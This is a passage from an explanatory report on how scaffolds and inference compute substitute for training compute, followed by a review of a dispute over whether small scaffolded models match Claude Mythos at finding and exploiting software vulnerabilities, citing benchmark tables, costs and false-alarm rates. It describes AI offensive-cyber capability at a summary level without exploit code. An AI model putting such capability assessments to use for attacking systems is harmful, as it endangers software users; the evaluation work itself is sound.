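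A poor scaffold can still greatly reduce a strong model's performance. Zhang and colleagues cite results on a small set of software bugs, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. On some harder tasks, stronger models also gain more from scaffolding. Hu and colleagues found this when agents had to build whole programs or complete open-ended tasks in a code repository. The more capable models gained more because only they could reliably use the extra scaffolding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants, predicting that better models would depend less on the scaffold. According to the summary in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, the most capable of the five models instead gained the most on the harder questions.

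## How much inference compute replaces training compute

Every scaffold described so far uses extra inference compute to get better results from the same weights. More training compute would also improve the results, so the two are partly substitutes. The *exchange rate* between them is the amount of extra inference compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute. If that amount were small and the rate held over a wide range, a model trained with little compute could match one trained with far more by using a lot of inference compute.

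### Estimates of the exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) reviewed several techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* and gave a rule of thumb that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of each technique's limits, converted here from orders of magnitude into factors.

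| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing less useful weights) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

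Inference compute can replace training compute over by far the widest range when answers are easy to check, because a reliable test keeps extra attempts useful for much longer. But each tenfold saving in training compute then takes a hundredfold increase in inference, the largest increase of any row in the table.

Later estimates are similar, though not independent. Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, citing Villalobos and Atkinson among others. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which performance usually levels off. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the inference compute can reduce training compute by a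 factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

### Curves of equal performance

On a graph of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that give the same score form a roughly L-shaped curve. Near the corner, more of one input makes up for less of the other. Along either arm, adding more of the plentiful input barely helps, because the scarce one limits the score.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula that produces this shape. They took the scaling law given earlier and added a term for repeated attempts:

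L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

Here *k* is the number of attempts, G and γ are additional fitted constants, and L falls as the chance that at least one attempt is right rises. Extra attempts shrink only the last term, so they can offset only limited cuts in parameters (P) or data (D).

Suppose limited training contributes 5 units to L and limited attempts contribute 15, and a tenfold increase in either training compute or attempts halves its contribution. Cutting training compute tenfold raises the training part from 5 to 10. To keep the total at 20, the attempts part has to fall from 15 to 10, which takes about 4 times as many attempts. After a second tenfold cut, the training part alone is 20, so no number of attempts can restore the original score. Even unlimited training would remove only 5 units, and the system would still need nearly 40% of the original attempts to keep the total at 20.

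According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, in practice inference compute can often replace training compute over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

Model developers and people who download open models have different reasons to trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users. If training with ten times more compute lets the company serve the same quality with ten times less, it can use 10 units on each and cut its total from 101 to 20. A company with many users therefore has reason to train more and use less compute per answer. Somebody who downloads the finished model for a few hard tasks doesn't have to supply the training compute, and can use far more inference compute per task than the company would offer the public.

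### Evidence from published test results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, looked for the same trade-off in newer models. It combined test results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each one, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models generated and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

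Scores rose with the number of tokens and then leveled off or fell for models from every half-year in the data. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score.

Over time, scores rose at every token count, and on most benchmarks the best score came at a higher token count than before. The gain from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, although on AIME it fell steadily. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve.

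The post's main figure is that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. This figure comes from GPQA Diamond, where a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. But those token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, though both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

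The comparison also measures inference in tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. A model with P parameters uses roughly 2 × P operations per token, so converting tokens to compute depends on how much of the tenfold difference in training compute came from parameters and how much from data.

| Source of the tenfold training gap | Active parameters, large model v small | Inference compute, small model v large |
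|---|---|---|
| More data only | equal | 14 times |
| Mostly more data, with parameters as in the gpt-oss pair below | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| Parameters and data in equal proportion | 3.2 times | 4.5 times |
| More parameters only | 10 times | 1.4 times |

The third row uses the standard assumption for models trained to get the lowest error from a given amount of compute, as do Pistillo and Villalobos. Under this assumption, the small model needed only 4.5 times as much inference compute (about 0.7 orders of magnitude), which is a better rate for small models than either the post or Villalobos and Atkinson give. But many recent small models were trained on far more data than this assumption implies, so one of the first two rows may be more accurate for them.

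Besides performing operations, the hardware running a model has to keep fetching stored data about earlier tokens as the model writes. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen et al., 2025) found that using a smaller model reduces this data surprisingly little. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB to store it for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with over 50 times the parameters, needs 8 GB. If the extra tokens all go into one long chain of reasoning, the total data fetched also rises with the square of the chain's length, so generating 14 times as many tokens means fetching nearly 200 times as much data.

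After accounting for this resource use, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens was worthwhile only for Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters. Below that size, switching to a larger model was better. The cutoff for another model family was 7 billion parameters. Either cutoff would be lower if the models attended to only some earlier tokens.

Roberts and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, which is to train a smaller model for longer and let it make more attempts. With training and inference compute held equal, their best 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best model trained by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. However, they counted only two operations per parameter for each token, tested models with under a billion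 parameters, and credited a model if any of its attempts was right. Even so, two models with the same training compute can gain very different amounts from inference compute.

### What comparisons across models cannot show

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are limited and that most training-compute figures for closed models are estimates with wide error bars. A more basic problem is that the curves connect results from different models, which differ in much more than training compute and tokens.

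A difference in release dates could by itself explain the post's central example. MIRI's estimate of progress implies that the training compute needed for a given score falls tenfold in about 7 to 10 months. If the models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP came out that much later than those trained with 10²⁵, better methods could account for the whole saving that the post attributes to inference. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's estimate suggests that the same confusion can distort estimates of progress. Newer models tend to use more inference compute, so some apparent progress in training may come from longer answers.

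Averaging the ten best scores in each band also favors bands with more models. The ten best of 100 models will usually score higher than the ten best of 12, even if the two groups are equally good on average. If few models use very large numbers of tokens, the curve could for this reason alone level off or fall at that end.

A plateau across models also doesn't show that any one model has stopped improving. Models may write more when they are struggling, which would make long answers look less useful than they are. Testing for a plateau requires running the same model at several inference budgets, as the UK AI Security Institute has done in work covered in a later section.

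The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, as Ruiloba Portilla notes, so it measures the benefit of writing longer answers but provides little evidence about scaffolds that make many attempts and check them. These methods have the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates.

### Two models from one developer

OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day and trained them with similar methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active parameters for the smaller model, and 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active for the larger. By Ruiloba Portilla's estimates, training the larger model took about 9 times as much compute.

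(The ratio is more reliable than the totals. OpenAI reports almost ten times fewer chip-hours for the smaller model, which supports it. But the estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger one would imply 160 trillion training tokens by the 6 × P × D formula, over four times as many as Qwen3 used.)

Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings produce longer chains of reasoning. The table shows OpenAI's scores for the lowest and highest settings. The models had no tools on AIME, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and HealthBench Hard consists of difficult conversations about health.

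| Benchmark | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 30.0 |

On the first four benchmarks, the small model at high effort beats the large one at low effort, so longer reasoning more than made up for a ninefold difference in training compute. On HealthBench Hard, longer reasoning made up for almost none of that difference. When both models use high effort, the large one scores higher on every benchmark, though by less than 2 points on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

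The same figures give rough compute-equivalent gains. On GPQA Diamond at low effort, nine times the training compute adds 10.3 points. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* found a close figure across many models, 12 points per tenfold increase. Switching the small model from low to high effort adds 14.7 points, about the gain expected from 23 times the training compute if the trend continued. On HealthBench Hard, the same switch adds about as much as 1.3 times the training compute would.

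Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model gained from the same proportional increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

The 5.15 ratio is fragile because each model's rate of gain comes from only two points, low and high effort. LLMBase's *gpt-oss-20B (high) vs gpt-oss-20B (low)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists SciCode scores of 34.0% and 34.4% for the small model at the two settings. If the ratio is based on those results, the small model hardly improved, and the large one gained perhaps 2 points. SciCode has a few hundred parts, so one more correct answer from the small model could have roughly halved the ratio. The small model's gain on tau2-bench was much clearer, from 50.3% to 60.2%.

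In the post's data, the larger model generally gained more per token on harder benchmarks, while the smaller one did relatively better on easier ones. Extra tokens therefore tend to widen the gap between the models on hard tasks. This supports the post's summary, which says that smaller models benefit more on easier tasks, but conflicts with its closing section, which says that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder, longer tasks.

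Difficulty and length don't explain everything. Fixing a software bug is a long task, yet extra effort raised the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 23 points and the larger model's by 15. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge tests such as GPQA Diamond to its size, which fits the earlier point that a model has to store facts. Extra reasoning probably replaces training best when the model can work out the answer from what it already knows.

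### What reasoning models gained

The estimate that reasoning models have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 comes from a similar comparison. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute and used it to estimate the training compute that a non-reasoning model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Dividing this by the training compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on, gave a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other pairs of models and other benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100. The extra training that turned these models into reasoning models probably added less than 20% to their training compute.

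Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude models to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The training and the extended thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be the product of two gains of about 3x.

Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. If those extra tokens improve results only as much as 3 times the training compute would, replacing a tenfold difference in training would take about 100 to 400 times the tokens. That is far more than the factor of 14 in Ruiloba Portilla's example. The gap may be partly because the less-trained models in that example were mostly reasoning models, so gains from reasoning training were counted as gains from longer answers. Epoch AI's estimates are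 too uncertain to settle how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute, but the extended thinking comparison has the advantage of using the same weights with and without thinking.

The gains also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Two that barely benefited were a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photo was taken.

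### Using inference to make training data

Inference compute can also improve the next model's weights. A developer can have a model make many attempts at each problem, keep the correct ones and train a new model on them. The new model may then do in one attempt what the old one did in many. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this use of inference in training from its use to improve answers after release.

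In the earlier example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time reaches 92% coverage with 50 attempts, and a reliable checker can pick out the correct solutions. If training on these solutions produces a model that succeeds 40% of the time, that model can use its 50 attempts on harder problems, and the process can repeat. The plateaus described above don't limit this process in the same way, because each round changes the weights.

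DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero similarly learned Go by playing against itself. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that its network played far better with search than without, and that more training made the search stronger. But the rules of Go determine who won, and many useful tasks have no such reliable check.

Most of the compute in such a process can go into generating data. If the model has P parameters and the developer keeps one attempt in 50, generation takes 50 × 2 × P operations per token kept. Training a model of the same size on that token once takes 6 × P, about a seventeenth as much. Counting only the training step would miss most of the compute used to make the new model.

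Ruiloba Portilla offers two trends as evidence that developers may be using this method. Relative to the size that would minimize error for their training compute, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks at a given level of performance has also fallen, at a median rate of 73-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raises it to 32,000-fold, and leaving out the lowest performance level then reduces it to 27-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also reports that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

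Both trends make training data cheaper to generate, but they would look much the same if developers only wanted to cut the cost of serving users. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data can't show whether developers are repeatedly training models on the results of heavy inference.

Epoch AI provides more direct evidence. *The promise of reasoning models* notes that the version of xAI's Grok-3 without reasoning did well on AIME 2025, which suggests that xAI trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. In a footnote to its estimate for reasoning models, Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek built a version of its R1 reasoning model on DeepSeek-V2.5, then used that version's outputs to help train DeepSeek-V3. This is one round of the process, but it doesn't show how much of V3's ability came from those outputs or whether further rounds would have added more.

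## Small models and software vulnerabilities: the dispute over Claude Mythos

Most of the tests so far measured mathematics, ordinary programming or office work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners because, it said, the model was so good at hacking. Critics soon replied that small, cheap models in good scaffolds could already do much of the same work. This dispute is the best public test of scaffolded small models in a dangerous domain.

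The dispute concerns two separate skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the program or input that uses it, for example to take control of a computer. An attacker needs both, but a defender can repair a flaw without building an exploit. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about yet. Most vulnerabilities that become public get an identifier called a CVE, so people often compare bug-finding systems by counting their CVEs.

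Small models matched Mythos at recognizing one fairly simple flaw. A scaffold that showed a cheap model every file in the core of an operating system found a few new flaws. But these models raised many false alarms, which somebody had to sort through. No public test shows a small model reliably finding the subtler flaws that Mythos found, or building exploits as well as Mythos does.

### What Anthropic claimed

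*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. A simple scaffold placed a program and its source code in an isolated container and ran Mythos in Claude Code with a short request to find a vulnerability. Mythos could run the program to test suspected flaws. To spread out the search, Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked through different files, starting with the most promising, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

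For flaws that corrupt memory, Mythos also had an excellent verifier, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues credit this tool for the lack of false positives in their search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

About a thousand runs of the scaffold on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

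Mythos improved most over earlier models at producing exploits. It and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 each had 250 tries at exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times and Opus 4.6 did so twice, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The article adds that Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and that the test left out some of the browser's defenses.

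### Recognizing a flaw in a snippet

Stanislav Fort published the best-known reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days. He founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities and uses models from several developers. His conclusion that the system matters more than the model is also AISLE's sales pitch. But AISLE published its transcripts, so others could check how it ran the tests.

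AISLE showed eight models the single function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos had built an exploit for this flaw that gave an attacker full control of the machine. The function copies incoming data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. AISLE told the models in the prompt that the data came from the network. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw.

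Not all eight models were small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters, and two others have 31 and 32 billion parameters, but DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion in total.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on several conditions that seem impossible to meet at once. One of them involves a comparison that gives the wrong result for certain extreme numbers, and AISLE prompted the models to consider how that comparison behaves. Even with this hint, only gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the whole explanation. Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recovered much of it, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe.

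These detection rates mean little without knowing how the models respond to sound code. After a reader noticed that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models three times each on the faulty and repaired versions. All 18 runs on the faulty version reported the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version also reported a vulnerability. Three models, including gpt-oss-20b, reported one in every run on both versions, so their answers didn't indicate whether the flaw was there. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six runs.

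Fort accepted this as a fair test and argued that it showed why a model needs a system around it to filter out mistakes.

### Scanning every file

AISLE then built such a system, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scaffold, called nano-analyzer, processes each file separately. The model writes a briefing on the file's security in one call and looks for flaws in a second. In further calls, it challenges each finding with the help of text searches through the rest of the code. The scaffold doesn't run the code or let the model choose where to look next.

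Fort first tested it on known flaws, giving it whole files instead of single functions. The table shows how many runs gave the right answer, which for the repaired file meant not reporting the flaw.

| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Same file, repaired | New FreeBSD bug | OpenSSL flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
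| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The second column shows the most impressive result. gpt-oss-20b wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function every time in the first test, but in the scaffold it cleared the repaired file every time and still found the real flaw in two of three runs.

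The last two columns are less informative because of how Fort chose the flaws. GPT-5.4 nano, the scaffold's default model, had already found the new FreeBSD bug when running in this scaffold. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, Fort tried a set of flaws that AISLE had found earlier and reported the one the models detected most reliably. Fort expects the scaffold would miss many of the others.

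In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano searched for unknown flaws in the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. It scanned about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scaffold's own checks, though Fort acknowledges that many were wrong. AISLE then reviewed the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores more deeply, with help from AI coding assistants. Some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and AISLE reported a 26-year-old memory flaw to FreeBSD's security team, which was still assessing its severity when Fort wrote.

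The model calls for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests in the table cost less than $100 in total. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to 200 times as much, but the two figures are hard to compare because AISLE's covers only model calls, not the time people spent on the review. Fort doesn't report how many of the 30 to 40 findings were false, or that the scaffold found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

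### Thirty findings, one of them real

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* repeated part of this work independently, although its author sells a course on the same methods. It ran AISLE's scaffold on about 50 files, including the one with the FreeBSD flaw, using gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B. All the model calls for the project, including failed runs, cost about $12.

At first, both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma analyzed the right function but hallucinated a safety check that was not in the code. gpt-oss-20b reported the flaw, but its answers were uncertain in two of the three rounds of checking, so the scaffold discarded the finding.

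Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar ran Gemma on the same file another 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time. gpt-oss-20b's finding passed the checking stage in 11 of 14 repeats, but those repeats started from a report the model had already written, so they don't measure how often it would write one. Because results vary this much, a single run can easily make a small model look much better or worse than it is.

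Repetition did not solve the false-alarm problem. Gemma's original run ended with 30 findings that the scaffold had accepted as valid. clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which could freeze the program but was unrelated to the target flaw. The 21 findings from gpt-oss-20b's run were also mostly noise. As with the imperfect verifiers described earlier, false alarms can outnumber real finds even at a low rate when flaws are rare. AISLE's scan of 35,000 files left only hundreds of findings, so the rate also varies widely.

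To shorten the lists, clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traced each finding back through the code to check whether an attacker could reach it. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to 4.

This is weaker evidence for the scaffold than it seems. Gemma's 30 findings did not include the target flaw. clearbluejar gave it to the new stage separately, and the stage kept it in all five runs. A diagram in the post nevertheless lists it among the five survivors. clearbluejar also doesn't say whether the one real defect survived, so the shorter list may have contained no real defects.

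### Finding a flaw with fewer hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much AISLE's first result depended on showing models the right function. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws to five large models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1, and ran each model eight times with a basic prompt.

When given a whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for the FreeBSD flaw and 1 of 40 for the OpenBSD flaw. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem in all 24 of their runs. Semgrep concluded that discovering a flaw is far harder than confirming one that someone else has found.

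GPT-5.4 correctly identified the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of 8 whole-file runs in Semgrep's test, but in 3 of 3 runs in AISLE's scaffold. One reason is that AISLE wrote its prompts for common memory flaws like this one. Another is that Semgrep counted a run as correct only if the flaw was the model's main finding, whereas AISLE's scaffold can report many findings for one file. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in 7 of 8 whole-file runs, but only after naming a different bug. The two results can therefore both be right. A scaffold that reports every suspected flaw will catch more real flaws but also produce more false alarms.

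*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports a more controlled test on six flaws linked to Mythos. Each model received the faulty file, tools for reading the code and three attempts per flaw. A validator stage reviewed the findings, and the researchers then compared them by hand with the published fixes.

| Model | Flaws found, out of 18 attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
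| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $61 |
| Claude Opus | 1 | $88 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | $3.50 |

No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The second model appears in the paper as Opus 4.7, but the identifier in the methods section belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so the result is probably not evidence about Opus 4.7.

Kimi K2's result is the most useful for judging AISLE's first test. Given an isolated function and some hints, Kimi K2 had recognized the FreeBSD flaw and explained much of the OpenBSD one. When given whole files and no hints, it proposed 21 flaws across all its attempts, but none was the one it was supposed to find. Some of the 21 may have been real bugs, and the whole-file test did not include a small model.

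The best result for a small model on this kind of task comes from *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things". It tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found, telling them which file to examine but not what to look for. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, found four, as many as GPT-5.5. One of those four was a hard flaw that only Claude Opus had found before. However, Gemma got extra attempts because its server kept crashing, while the other models ran once per flaw. Full agent scaffolds did not improve any model's results on this test and usually cost more.

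### Who has found more since

Searching for new flaws avoids the problem of hints, because nobody knows the answers in advance. But the results depend heavily on how much each side spends on searching, and that is rarely public.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software with Mythos. More searching could explain much of the increase, even if older models would have found the same flaws. Epoch AI therefore considered Mythos's lead in finding flaws unclear. It thought the model's advantages were more likely to be raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

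The evidence for those two advantages is incomplete. According to Help Net Security, Mythos produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May and judged 90.8% to be real, a far better rate than Gemma's 1 in 30. But those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the share of real vulnerabilities may be lower among the other 21,000. Mythos also overstated severity. Of the flaws that later received CVEs, it had rated eight as critical, and only one of those kept that rating after review.

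In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, published after Mythos's release, Fort made the stronger claim that AISLE matches Mythos at finding zero-days, though not at writing exploits. In FreeBSD, each company received public credit for three CVEs from the same release cycle, and AISLE found its three after the best-known flaw found by Anthropic had been fixed. In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE received credit for five CVEs and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had also reported.

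The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley tracks CVEs that AI agents discover. According to Fort, it ranked AISLE first in three of its eight categories and Anthropic first in one. In a later forum comment, Fort wrote that AISLE was ahead of Anthropic in four of the eight, including the total number of CVEs.

The two systems have also searched curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's developers judged that only one was real and that its severity was low. The next release of curl had a record 18 CVEs, and AISLE (2026) says it found six of them. In late August, curl's founder wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. AISLE then submitted 29 reports and found six more CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

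This is good evidence that a well-designed system can find flaws that Mythos misses. It is weak evidence about small models, because the models AISLE uses could be very large. Fort says only that they include widely available models and others derived from open ones. The counts also don't show how much either company spent, or how many false reports AISLE's staff removed before contacting the developers.

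In August, Semgrep was able to test Mythos directly. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used code with 144 known flaws, all of a type that lets a user reach other people's data by changing an identifier. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Share of known flaws found | Share of reports that were right | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not reported |
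| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |

Mythos did poorly on Semgrep's benchmark, but the comparison may be unfair to it. Mythos was available only in Anthropic's own security scaffold, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt written for the test. On the same benchmark, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. Semgrep also scored Mythos with a language model and the other models with fixed matching rules. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos by about three flaws, and GLM-5.2 is a leading open model, not a small one.

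Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has helped to find. The Next Web reported that the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws, partly from the Berkeley data, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them by mid-2026. That is about the same proportion as for all vulnerabilities. The number of flaws a system finds is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

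### Building exploits

Mythos has a much clearer lead in exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos scored about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead. On ExploitGym, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

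Small models have mostly been asked to describe exploits rather than build them. In the first AISLE test, Fort asked seven of the eight models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. Several suggested plausible plans, but none proposed the step Fort considered most creative in Mythos's exploit. AISLE did not try any of the plans, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Fort expects that tools and an agent loop would narrow the gap.

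A broader test by the security company Forescout also found that building exploits was the harder part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that all 50 models Forescout tested could complete vulnerability research tasks, but only half could build working exploits. A year earlier, 93% had failed at exploits. Forescout named Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 as the two most capable models, so this ability is no longer limited to closed models.

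The scaffold also affects how well models write exploits. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compared two scaffolds using the same Claude models, prompts and limits on tool calls. Claude Code solved 31 of 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 20. Most of the difference came from Linux tasks; on 20 Windows tasks, Claude Code solved 5 and OpenCode solved 6.

The most detailed evidence about small models concerns an earlier step, building an input that triggers a known flaw. This requires more than recognizing the flaw, but it falls short of an exploit that gives an attacker control. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models a program's source code and a description of a flaw. The model had to write a file that crashed the faulty version of the program but not the repaired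 one. Each model ran three times on each of ten tasks in the same scaffold, with a two-hour limit per run. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Model | Six easier tasks (18 runs) | Four harder tasks (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
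| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, compressed | 13 | 8 |

Even the 4-billion-parameter model solved most of the six easier tasks, although in two of them almost any file would crash the program. On the harder tasks, both model size and generation mattered. The compressed version of Qwen3.8 did better than the full version partly because it ran faster; the full version ran out of time in 7 of its 12 runs on those tasks.

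In nearly every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the model identified the right function and cause. The models failed when they tried to turn a correct diagnosis into a working file. In one run, a 27-billion-parameter model submitted 243 different files, all beginning with the same formatting mistake. The program rejected each file before reaching the faulty code, and the feedback did not include the reason.

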